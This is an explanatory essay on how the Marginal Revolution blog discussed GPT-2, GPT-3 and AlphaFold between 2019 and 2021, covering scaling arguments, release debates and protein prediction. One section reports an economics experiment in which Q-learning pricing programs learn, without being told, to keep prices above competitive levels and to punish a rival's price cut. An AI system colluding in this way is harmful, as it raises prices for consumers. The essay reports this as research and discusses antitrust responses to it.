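# Marginal Revolution on GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold, 2019 to 2021

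## The blog, its two authors and the arrival of GPT-2 in 2019

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University, started in August 2003. Between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022, they wrote about three AI systems. Two were text-writing programs from the San Francisco company OpenAI, GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. The third was AlphaFold, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. As economists, Cowen and Tabarrok were interested in whether such programs would change how people work and how fast economies grow.

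When they started the blog, Cowen and Tabarrok would have considered a few thousand academic readers a runaway success, according to *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary*, an episode of Cowen's interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Within a decade the blog was one of the most widely read economics blogs in the world. Cowen's site, *Welcome to the author website of Professor Tyler Cowen*, lists him as chairman and general director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason, and as co-founder with Tabarrok of Marginal Revolution University, an online teaching platform. In these years he also wrote a regular column for Bloomberg.

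Most posts are short, and many consist of a long quotation with a sentence or two of comment. Cowen also posts excerpts from his Bloomberg columns and answers emails from readers. In one week of February 2019, Marginal Revolution (2019) carried travel tips for a reader on the way to India, a primer on Amazon's taxes, a review of a Chinese science fiction film and a post on jury selection. Nearly every day the blog also publishes a numbered list of "assorted links", with little or no comment. The list for Monday 25 February included an article on face and voice recognition for Chinese pigs. Linking to or quoting something doesn't mean the blogger agrees with it, so anyone who wants to know what Cowen or Tabarrok thought about AI has to look for the sentences they wrote themselves.

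Cowen's main statement on AI before 2019 was his book *Average Is Over* (2013). Its central example is freestyle chess, in which players may consult computer programs during the game. By then programs could beat any grandmaster, but a person who knew which program to trust in which position could use them to beat a program playing alone. Some of the best freestyle players were mediocre at ordinary chess. Cowen expected that, in the same way, people whose skills complemented intelligent machines would earn much more, people whose skills competed with them would earn less, and fewer people would earn middle incomes. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

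Tabarrok instead emphasized that the benefits of AI would reach most people, much as smartphones had. He said this in a question-and-answer session on the website Quora, whose date is uncertain. The blog Afflictor reported the exchange, and its writer wanted to ask a follow-up question. Cowen's book was mostly about earning a good wage in a world full of such tools, which is a separate matter from having cheap access to them.

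### Next-word prediction and GPT-2

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow: a high one to "mat", a lower one to "roof", almost none to "parliament". (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Multiplying such predictions gives the probability of a whole passage:

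P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. During training, the program works through a huge body of text. At each word it receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the penalty. To write, the program picks a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

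Training a model to predict the next word might produce more than fluent filler, because predicting well across a wide enough range of text requires other abilities. To predict the end of a sentence that begins "In French, this means", a model needs some French. In the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford (2019) and his co-authors at OpenAI suspected that AI systems generalised badly because researchers trained each one on a single task with a narrow set of data. They trained GPT-2 only on next-word prediction, but used 40 gigabytes of varied text from web pages. As a rough filter for quality, they took only pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three net votes.

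The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. It beat the best published results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction without any training on those tests. It could also attempt translation and summary without being specifically taught to, though the results were poor compared with those of specialised systems. It caught public attention because it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs and mostly stay on the subject.

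OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. According to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, OpenAI released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. It staggered the releases to give other researchers time to study the risks and build tools for detecting machine-written text.

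Many specialists disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and the press should leave it alone, while others saw no reason for secrecy except publicity. These complaints support each other, because if GPT-2 was an ordinary model made larger, others could build it too, and withholding it would hamper honest researchers without stopping a determined propagandist. Critics also argued that Photoshop had let anyone fake pictures without any great disaster. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, replied that wide access to AI is not good in itself and that the Photoshop comparison is weaker than it looks.

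Several researchers did reproduce GPT-2, in whole or in part, during 2019, according to CSET's account. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. Cost was not much of a barrier either. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, put the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 specialised chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. By January 2026 he could train a model with a better score for about $73. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore only delay its spread, in this case by nine months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that caution had worked or that there had been little to fear.

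### Marginal Revolution in the weeks of the announcement

GPT-2 does not appear in Marginal Revolution's posts from about 12 to 14 February 2019 or from about 18 to 28 February, leaving aside any link lists for the 19th and 21st and a few single links later in the month. The posts on those days included Cowen's column on social media and happiness and a post on patent lawsuits in Texas. The two authors may still have covered the news, because these dates leave out 15 to 17 February, the days right after the announcement, when a link was most likely. They also leave out November, when OpenAI released the full model.

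The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about GPT-2 that month, comparing its output to dreams. Another blog, (Roughly) Daily, quoted his half-joking conclusion that a brain running at 5 per cent of capacity was about as good as the best AI of 2019. The late-February posts do not mention the essay, although one quotes Alexander at length on the gap between wages and productivity and disputes part of his analysis. A reader had suggested his wages piece, so the quotation is weak evidence that either economist was following Alexander's blog closely at the time.

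On 27 February Cowen posted excerpts from a long interview with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and was a co-founder of OpenAI. Cowen, who said he was playing the sceptic about venture capital, suggested that the industry had reached a slight lull after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, with no clear next big thing. Altman agreed about the lull but predicted that, unless the world destroyed itself very soon, a technological wave bigger than any before it would come. The three passages Cowen posted cover venture capital, pessimism as an investing mistake and whether Altman would have backed the young Napoleon, and do not mention language models.

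A day or so later Cowen sketched a theory of breakthroughs, warning that he did not yet believe it himself. He proposed that great advances come when many favourable conditions happen to coincide, which makes them hard to predict, and that one advance makes others nearby more likely. He named two candidates for the next one: some form of brain engineering, and institutions that make lasting peace more probable. He did not name AI, although GPT-2 had been announced two weeks earlier. He offered the two candidates as possibilities and not as a full list, so the omission suggests that AI was not at the front of his mind, but it is weak evidence of what he would have said if asked. The omission fits one of his own premises, that people who judge by the standards of the last breakthrough usually find the next one hard to see.

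### Pricing algorithms that collude

The blog did cover AI in the week of the GPT-2 announcement, but a different kind of AI. Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019) appeared shortly before the links post for Thursday 14 February. Archived copies have no byline, so its opinions can be credited to the blog but not safely to Cowen or Tabarrok. The post was about an experiment by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, and most of its text came from their summary, VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion*.

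The experiment used a standard model of collusion, the repeated pricing game. In each round, competing firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers tend to move to the cheaper seller. Suppose two firms each earn 10 when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge the competitive price, and a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15. If they meet only once, each does better by undercutting, so the price falls to the competitive level. If they meet repeatedly, a firm that undercuts gains 5 now but loses 4 in every later round in which its rival responds with low prices. After two such rounds it has lost more than it gained, so undercutting is a mistake if the firm cares enough about future profits. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

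Calvano and his co-authors had simple programs set prices using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the current and future profit from every possible price, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate slightly towards the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the next round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly price.

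High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the economists took control of one program after prices had settled and forced it to cut its price to the competitive level for a single round. The other program immediately lowered its own price, though not all the way to the competitive level, and this made the cut unprofitable. Over the following rounds, both programs raised their prices back to where they had been. The theory of collusion requires this pattern of punishment followed by a return to high prices. The pattern persisted with three or four firms, with firms of unequal strength and with random shocks to the market, whereas human subjects in similar experiments could hardly ever coordinate without talking, except in the simplest two-player case.

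The word "quickly" in the post's title overstates the programs' speed, since they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A computer can run that many rounds in little time, but they would take far too long in a real shop, so a firm would have to train its program first in a simulated market, which may not resemble the real one.

The blogger went further on policy than the economists, who wanted more research before any change in the rules. The blogger explained that tacit collusion is legal because it is virtually impossible to prove among humans. AI would make it far more common, the blogger argued, but perhaps also easier to prove, provided that antitrust officials had the power to inspect the pricing programs: "No need to torture the data when you can torture the AIs." Calvano and his colleagues had rerun a program's decision with one price changed, which an investigator cannot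 do with a human manager's decision.

Seven years later, the legal scholar Sethi developed much the same idea in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), which gives two reasons why tacit collusion is lawful. The blog gave only the first, that parallel prices prove little because independent firms may be reacting sensibly to the same market. The second is that even with proof, a court would lack a good remedy. It would have to regulate prices itself or restrict their publication, and either would do more harm than good. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms help courts overcome both problems. But California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, targets only explicit collusion through shared pricing tools, according to an analysis on SCOCAblog, a site about California's courts. The programs in the experiment learned separately and shared nothing, so such a law would not cover them.

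The blog covered the experiment again when the *American Economic Review* published it. Marginal Revolution's *Do algorithms collude?* (2020) answers "Yes, in short" and then quotes the abstract.

### Deep fakes and faked text

Cowen made only one remark that week related to OpenAI's worry about misuse. It came in a Bloomberg column on blackmail, which he excerpted on Marginal Revolution as *Seven lessons about blackmail* (2019). The column most likely appeared before the GPT-2 news, so it was not a response to OpenAI. Cowen wrote it after two scandals. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had accused a tabloid's publisher of threatening to print his intimate photographs, and a racist picture had surfaced from the old yearbook page of Ralph Northam, the governor of Virginia. Cowen's fourth lesson was that fears of a new era of blackmail through doctored images and deep fakes (phony but convincing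 videos) "may be overblown, or at least premature". He observed that hardly anyone in either case disputed that the material was genuine, and that people argued instead about where it had come from and what it meant.

OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the same technology. Its announcement compared GPT-2 with deep fakes and warned that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, as it already had to be of images. The two positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cowen had in mind a single forgery aimed at a famous person such as Bezos, who is fairly well protected because reporters and lawyers would examine it closely. OpenAI feared large volumes of easily produced text that nobody would examine, such as fake reviews or comments from invented citizens. A sceptic could still answer on Cowen's behalf that lies were easy to write long before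 GPT-2, and that people often share them to show which side they are on, whatever the quality of the fake.

It was fair in 2019 to call worries about deepfakes "premature", but "overblown" now looks less accurate. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026) judges that both parts of a 2019 warning are coming true, with fakes spreading false information and also reducing people's confidence in what is real. The second part bears directly on Cowen's evidence. In 2019 he could take comfort that nobody seriously doubted the Bezos messages or the Northam photograph, but once convincing fakes are common, a politician can claim that a genuine photograph is fake.

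## GPT-3 in July 2020: a reader's email and Cowen's column

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, fifteen months after announcing GPT-2. GPT-3 had much the same design and training task as GPT-2 but was far larger, with 175 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion, and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text compared with 40. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on such models found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from enlarging the model and its data.

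GPT-3's main new ability was picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Until then, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular job had usually "fine-tuned" it, meaning they trained it further on thousands of worked examples, which changed its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters alone and put the examples in the prompt. For a translation, they would give the model some English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence, so that the most likely continuation was the missing French. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 word fragments at once, which was usually enough for between 10 and 100 examples. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

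On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so the larger model raised the score far more than the examples did. The best specially trained systems scored above 90. On trivia questions with nothing to look up, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right without examples and 71.2 per cent with them, as good as any fine-tuned system that also had nothing to look up. It did badly at judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training. The difference hardly matters to a user, who in either case could type a few lines instead of training the model.

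### The reader's email of 19 July

Cowen's first Marginal Revolution post on the model, *GPT-3, etc*, consists of an email from an unnamed reader. Cowen introduced it by writing "I do not really have an opinion of my own yet", so the forecasts in it are the reader's.

The reader's evidence came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which players type what they want to do and a language model writes what happens next. A paid version, at about $6 a week, ran on GPT-3. Players had found that with the right prompt they could stop playing the game and talk to the model about anything. One player reported that the model had written computer code and poetry, tutored them in pharmacology, and translated between English, French and Chinese. Another posted a conversation with it about the experience of being an AI.

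The reader roughly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and can also solve general problems. The AI Dungeon examples seemed to the reader to show preliminary versions of both abilities. The reader had expected AGI in 20 to 50 years but could now imagine textbooks naming 2020 or 2021 as the year when "preliminary AGI first emerged".

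The examples could not support that much. They came from a discussion thread collecting amazing things GPT-3 had done, and players don't post their dull failures there. The reader was aware of the problem and added "if the author is to be believed". No one had run a Turing test either, because the players knew they were talking to a program. The examples did show that a single program, sold as a game, could make a fair attempt at several jobs that had previously needed separate systems, and that part of the email has held up.

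The reader also made a forecast from the models' sizes, putting the step from the original GPT to GPT-2 at about tenfold in 8 months and the step to GPT-3 at about a hundredfold in 14. The original GPT, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters, which Brown and colleagues round to 100 million. The first step was therefore 13-fold in 8 months and the second 117-fold in 15, so the reader's figures were close. The two steps also imply almost exactly the same pace, with the number of parameters doubling about every 2.2 months:

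size after t months ≈ 175 billion × 2^(t/2.2)

At that pace a model would have had about 8 trillion parameters by May 2021 and well over 300 trillion by May 2022. Nothing of the kind appeared. Competitors needed about 11 months just to match GPT-3, according to *July 2021 News* (2021), a newsletter by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and the start-up AI21 Labs then offered the public a model with 178 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion, about three times as many as GPT-3. (A few models passed a trillion in 2021, but they used only a small part of their parameters for each word.)

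Cost alone ruled out the projection. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. A model 2,000 times larger would have cost at least $10 billion even if cost rose only in proportion to size, and it rises faster because larger models also need more text. Others made milder forecasts. Andy Jones thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more to scale GPT up another hundredfold. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) quoted his essay later that July.

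The reader's actual prediction was more modest, "a much more powerful release" within one to two years. Whether it came true depends on what counts as such a release. In 2021 OpenAI produced Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on billions of lines of public code. It solved 28.8 per cent of a set of programming problems, according to OpenAI's *A Research Agenda For Assessing The Economic Impacts Of Code Generation Models*. PaLM was stronger than GPT-3 across the board and arrived inside the two years, but Google did not open it to the public then. Ordinary users got ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 28 and 32 months after the email. The reader was right that a much stronger model was coming soon, but somewhat early about when people could use it. Parameter counts turned out to be a poor guide to a model's strength. In 2022 DeepMind showed that a model with 70 billion parameters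 could beat much larger ones if it trained on more text.

### Cowen's column

Within three days, Cowen gave his opinion in a Bloomberg column, *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs* (Cowen, 2020). He ranked GPT-3 with the pandemic and the presidential election as a contender for the most newsworthy event of the year. He compared it to giving computers the same facility with words that they had long had with numbers, and with images since about 2012. He admitted that he was not a tech person and did not understand much about the model. He relied partly on the excitement of people who were closer to it, such as the investor Daniel Gross, who called it a landmark.

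Cowen did not address the reader's claim about AGI. He wrote that GPT-3 was built for "generality and depth" rather than to pass the Turing test, and that this meant giving bad answers to many queries. He suggested that being weird sometimes is a necessary part of being smart. His account described the model's behavior well, but it is doubtful as an explanation of how the model worked. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue human writing as a human would, which is close to what the Turing test requires, and its generality was a by-product of that training.

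Cowen suggested using GPT-3 for conversation, translation, answering email, some programming, help with medical diagnoses and perhaps, someday, therapy. People now use language models for all of these. But his description of GPT-3 was generous for 2020, especially his claim that it was "generally good at common sense". In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis reported 157 tests of this ability from August 2020. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague ran the tests for them, and they judged the model's grasp of everyday situations unreliable. Even Branwen, a great admirer of GPT-3, listed common-sense reasoning among its weak scores, though he blamed bad prompts and the way the model breaks up words.

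Cowen's boldest commercial forecast was about search. He wrote that GPT-3 had the potential to outperform Google for many queries, and that this "could give rise to a highly profitable company". GPT-3's trivia scores show why he might think so, but GPT-3 itself was not the product, since it could not look anything up and got nearly three questions in ten wrong. Its successors can search the web, and many people now ask a chatbot the questions they once typed into Google. Google has responded by placing AI-written answers above its own links. Cowen was right about the queries and half right about the company. OpenAI's revenue has reached tens of billions of dollars a year, but it has spent enormous sums on computing to get there, and Google is still a giant in search and has become a leading maker of language models.

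Cowen also imagined "a Siri-like voice-activated assistant that actually did your intended bidding". This took longer than the chatbots, because an assistant has to act as well as talk, and GPT-3 produced only text. In 2026 people can buy agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for them, so he was right, though he set no date. He also suggested that GPT-3 might generate an entire ecosystem of spin-offs and auxiliary companies, and it has. An early example was Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, which GitHub announced within a year of the column.

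Cowen offered OpenAI as a counterexample to the argument that the largest technology companies have too much market power, calling it "a relatively young and less capitalized upstart" that was ahead of Google, Facebook and Amazon. OpenAI was ahead, but it was less independent than this suggests. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and in September 2020, two months after the column, Microsoft announced that it had exclusive access to GPT-3's underlying model, as the blog post *GitHub Copilot* (2021) recounts. Researchers at Google had also developed the network's basic design.

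The other claim was that GPT-3 showed the health of the Bay Area and hence of the American economy, since the innovation had come to the United States before China and reflected "the power of decentralized institutions". The American lead has lasted but is now narrow. The strongest models in 2026 are American, while the best downloadable ones are Chinese and some months behind. GPT-3 alone could not show whether decentralised institutions produced the lead. Branwen had a more specific explanation for both of Cowen's observations. He thought that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people but did not believe that simply making models larger would work, and that Chinese companies neglected other areas because there was so much money in surveillance and online shopping.

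Some of the column is too vague to score. Cowen wrote that GPT-3 had "the potential to rapidly improve", which would have been true of almost any outcome except no improvement at all. Most of his forecasts contain "could" or "potential", and none has a date. His record therefore looks better than that of the reader, who named a period and so could be proved wrong.

#### The dangers he named

Cowen devoted one of the column's thirteen paragraphs to dangers. If a prompt contained ethnic or racial words, GPT-3 could produce "unappetizing responses". A more advanced version might be a powerful tool for surveillance of written text and transcribed conversations. Software that could impersonate its owner by email might leave people unsure whom they were talking to. Cowen hoped that protective mechanisms would "at least limit some of these problems". His worry about impersonation was a change from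 February 2019, when he thought fears about doctored images might be overblown. He didn't mention the mass production of false news, which OpenAI had stressed as a danger of GPT-2, although Brown and colleagues had found that people struggled to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

Cowen gave the possibility of an AI takeover a single sentence. "We have not quite entered the era where 'Skynet goes live'", he wrote, referring to the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and he then called the advance welcome and hopeful. The joke relies on readers already finding a takeover far-fetched, and he gave no argument that one was impossible, or even unlikely later on.

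Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3*, which carried Cowen's excerpt from the column, stops after the paragraph on the Turing test. It includes the uses and the challenge to Google but omits the dangers, Skynet, the upstart and China, so people who read only the blog did not see those parts. Cowen evidently still liked the column years later, since he reposted parts of it in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now* (2025). Tabarrok wrote neither of the July posts, so they don't show his view of GPT-3.

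### Does better prediction bring understanding?

The reader's email drew 52 comments within weeks. One of the longest came from William Benzon, an independent scholar who had trained in computational linguistics under David Hays, one of the field's founders. Benzon reprinted the comment on his blog, New Savanna, and expanded it into a working paper in August. He called GPT-3 a Rubicon, meaning that there was no going back, and possibly a Waterloo.

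He feared a Waterloo because he had seen such defeats before. Hays had lived through the collapse of machine translation research in the mid-1960s, after researchers had promised too much. Benzon had expected programs built on explicit rules and symbols to read Shakespeare in an interesting way, but that approach collapsed in the mid-1980s. When he announced the paper on New Savanna, he warned that the builders of GPT-3 might likewise walk off a cliff and find themselves "standing proudly in mid-air".

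Benzon distinguished words from meanings. A text is a one-dimensional string of word forms, but he proposed that meanings lie in a space of many dimensions in the mind, and that a writer's train of thought traces a path through that space. GPT-3 receives only the strings, but because minds produced them, it can partly reconstruct those paths from the order and spacing of the words. Benzon therefore considered GPT-3 a very limited model of the mind. He still denied that it understood anything, because much of common sense comes from living in the physical world with a body that evolved over millions of years, and GPT-3 had no body. He thought AI would need to add something like the explicit mental models of the older symbolic programs to go further. He considered AGI too ill-defined to be a useful idea, and he thought a machine that bootstraps itself to superintelligence was a fantasy.

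Branwen had argued the other side two months before the email, in the first version of *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote it for his *May 2020 News* (2020) and later expanded it. The hypothesis is that simple networks and simple training methods produce intelligence when applied on a large enough scale, without special machinery for reasoning or common sense.

His argument uses the training penalty for wrong predictions, measured here in bits. Guessing a fair coin toss carries a penalty of one bit. A program with no information about a text needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning words and spelling to 3 or 4. At between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People score about 0.7. Branwen thought that most of what we call intelligence lies in this small remaining gap. For example, in the sentence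 "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that cannot connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" at even odds, which adds one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only about 0.014 bits per character. Errors about whether someone in a story is alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer are rarer and add even less on average. To remove them all, a model would have to keep track of people, objects and causes.

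A model might instead reach a low penalty by memorising its training data. Branwen argued that memorising becomes the harder option as the data grow. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a table of them all would take up far more of the network than a general method of addition. A small model with little data can do well enough with memorised fragments, but a large model with a lot of data does better by finding the method.

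Branwen admitted that this had never quite convinced him and that it felt like a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but getting near perfection might take more text than exists, or the model might spend its whole capacity on surface detail. What changed his mind was that GPT-3 stayed on the curve that smaller models had traced:

penalty ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computation used in training. One unit is the amount that a machine doing a million billion operations a second completes in a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a penalty of 1.73. A thousand times more computation would reduce it to 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the penalty by only about a tenth, but the curve showed no sign of flattening in 2020. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a lower penalty would bring. Branwen said he did not know what a successor would learn, and neither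 did anyone else he knew of.

Benzon and Branwen disagreed about how much a model could learn about the world from text. Benzon thought that common sense depends on bodily experience that writing leaves out. Branwen thought that people rely on logic and causality whenever they write, so a good enough text predictor must learn them. Events have favoured Branwen on the question of ability, since language models kept improving as they grew and the collapse that Benzon feared has not come. But developers also added images, human feedback and practice at solving problems to text prediction. In 2020 Branwen had asked whether people would soon be discussing a model a hundred times larger, trained on video and pictures as well as text, that learned by practising thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes". The purest version of his hypothesis, that bigger text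 predictors would be enough, remains untested.

Benzon's claim that GPT-3 lacked understanding is harder to judge, because he meant understanding as philosophers use the word, and test scores can't settle that. His complaint that nobody knew what the model was doing inside is still reasonable. He also wrote in his comment that machines struggle to learn the natural world, but that computation is their native environment and GPT-3 could already write code. That was a good guess, since programming became one of the first jobs that language models changed.

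### Philosophers, Oscar the Grouch and "Janet Yellen"

Marginal Revolution (2020) returned to GPT-3 in its links for 31 July, where it listed "GPT-3 responds to the philosophers" and marked it "Recommended", as it does with only a minority of links. Nine philosophers had written short essays about the model for *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection that Zimmermann introduced as guest editor, and people had then used GPT-3 to generate replies. The blog quoted a line from one of the replies: "I was a computer, and no amount of self-reflection would change that fact."

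*An AI does a CWT between me and “Janet Yellen”* (Cowen, 2022) is an imaginary episode of Conversations with Tyler with the US Treasury secretary as guest. Cowen posted it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Michael Tolhurst wrote the prompts, and Cowen linked to the program without naming it. Branwen's *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory* lists the piece, which suggests that the program was a GPT model but does not show which one.

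The program reproduced the format of Cowen's interviews. The imaginary Cowen asks whether things are overrated or underrated, as the real one does with his guests. The imaginary Yellen calls Bitcoin overrated, the Federal Reserve properly rated and academic economists a bit overrated, which is roughly how a cautious official would answer. She begins four of her five main answers by saying that the question is tough. Cowen did not judge the result, and linked to another conversation, between himself and Oscar the Grouch.

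## AlphaFold, science and the question of whether stagnation was ending

On 30 November 2020, four months after Cowen's column on GPT-3, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Cowen had been arguing for almost ten years that technological progress had slowed. AlphaFold did in hours or less a job that could take a scientist years, so it raised the question of whether AI might speed progress up again.

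### From a protein's sequence to its shape

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in a living cell, such as digesting food and copying DNA. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, and a gene specifies their order. The chain folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Reading the order is now cheap, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. Researchers often have to crystallize the protein and work out where its atoms are from the way the crystal scatters X-rays, and some proteins never form a usable crystal.

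A computer cannot find the shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Some researchers instead simulated the physical forces between the atoms, which works for small proteins but needs enormous amounts of computing. D. E. Shaw Research built special supercomputers for these simulations. A former junior member of that company's project wrote *What is the “protein folding problem”?*, a short explainer that The Roots of Progress published on the day of the announcement.

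AlphaFold uses evolutionary evidence to predict a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species have somewhat different sequences but nearly the same shape. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often survives only when a matching change occurs in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold collects the related sequences, estimates which positions are close, converts the estimates into three-dimensional coordinates and repeats the process several times to refine them. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and placed in a public archive over several decades.

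### The blind test

The announcement followed AlphaFold's results at CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction held every two years. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB 2020), the organisers give each team the sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams therefore cannot look up the answers or adjust their programs to fit them.

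The main accuracy score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 80 per cent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 92 per cent within 2, 97 per cent within 4 and 99 per cent within 8 would score 92. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy from, its median was 87. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on such proteins in 2018. It won that year, but only barely in ASBMB's judgement.

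DeepMind later reported that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. That measure excludes the worst-placed 5% of each protein. Over whole chains, where a single misplaced loop can sharply raise the average error, only about a third of the predictions had a typical error below 2 ångströms. AlphaFold's lead was very large on both measures, but only some of its predictions were "as good as an experiment".

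DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in July 2021, along with the code. A week later it opened a free database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Kleywegt (2021), in *AlphaFold DB*, told fellow structural biologists that the database contained about 365,000 structures from more than 20 species and would grow to an estimated 130 million. According to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021), early partners were already using the predictions to study neglected diseases, antibiotic resistance and the recycling of plastics. The database passed 200 million structures a year later.

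Kahn (2022) reported in *Fortune* that only 17 per cent of human proteins had known structures before the database. DeepMind, however, gave 17 per cent as the share of amino acids in human proteins that experiments had covered. The predictions covered nearly all human proteins, but DeepMind was confident about only 58 per cent of the amino acids. Many of the rest belong to stretches that may have no fixed shape.

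### What specialists thought it had solved

Newspapers reported that DeepMind had solved protein folding, and several specialists objected to the phrase. Dill and MacCallum's *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* had split the problem into three questions some years earlier: what physical code makes a sequence take its shape, how proteins fold so fast, and whether a computer can predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold gave a strong answer only to the third. It predicts the finished shape without showing how the chain gets there.

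The structural biologist Stephen Curry stated his objection in the title of his Occam's Typewriter post, *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020). Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had worked on prediction himself, was more willing to call AlphaFold a solution, at least for the static shape of a single protein. He subtitled his assessment, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "It feels like one's child has left home." He and Curry disagreed more about what counted as "solved" than about what AlphaFold could do.

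The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes about the drug industry, warned that unknown protein structures were not one of the big obstacles to developing drugs. Espen (2020), in *Linkfest 2020-12-04*, agreed but hoped that the advance would lead to others, such as predicting what a protein does. Lowe's point matters for any economic forecast because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are unsafe. Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist design a molecule that sticks to the protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

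### What the blog published

The blog first reacted within hours, late on 30 November, when a gloomy post on Covid-19 headlines ended "Let's hope the morning is cheerier! Protein folding!" (Marginal Revolution, 2020). The archived copy has no byline. The next day, *Tuesday assorted links* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) included "More on Deep Mind and protein structures" with no comment. Cowen then mentioned the result in a December post on stagnation and in a Bloomberg column.

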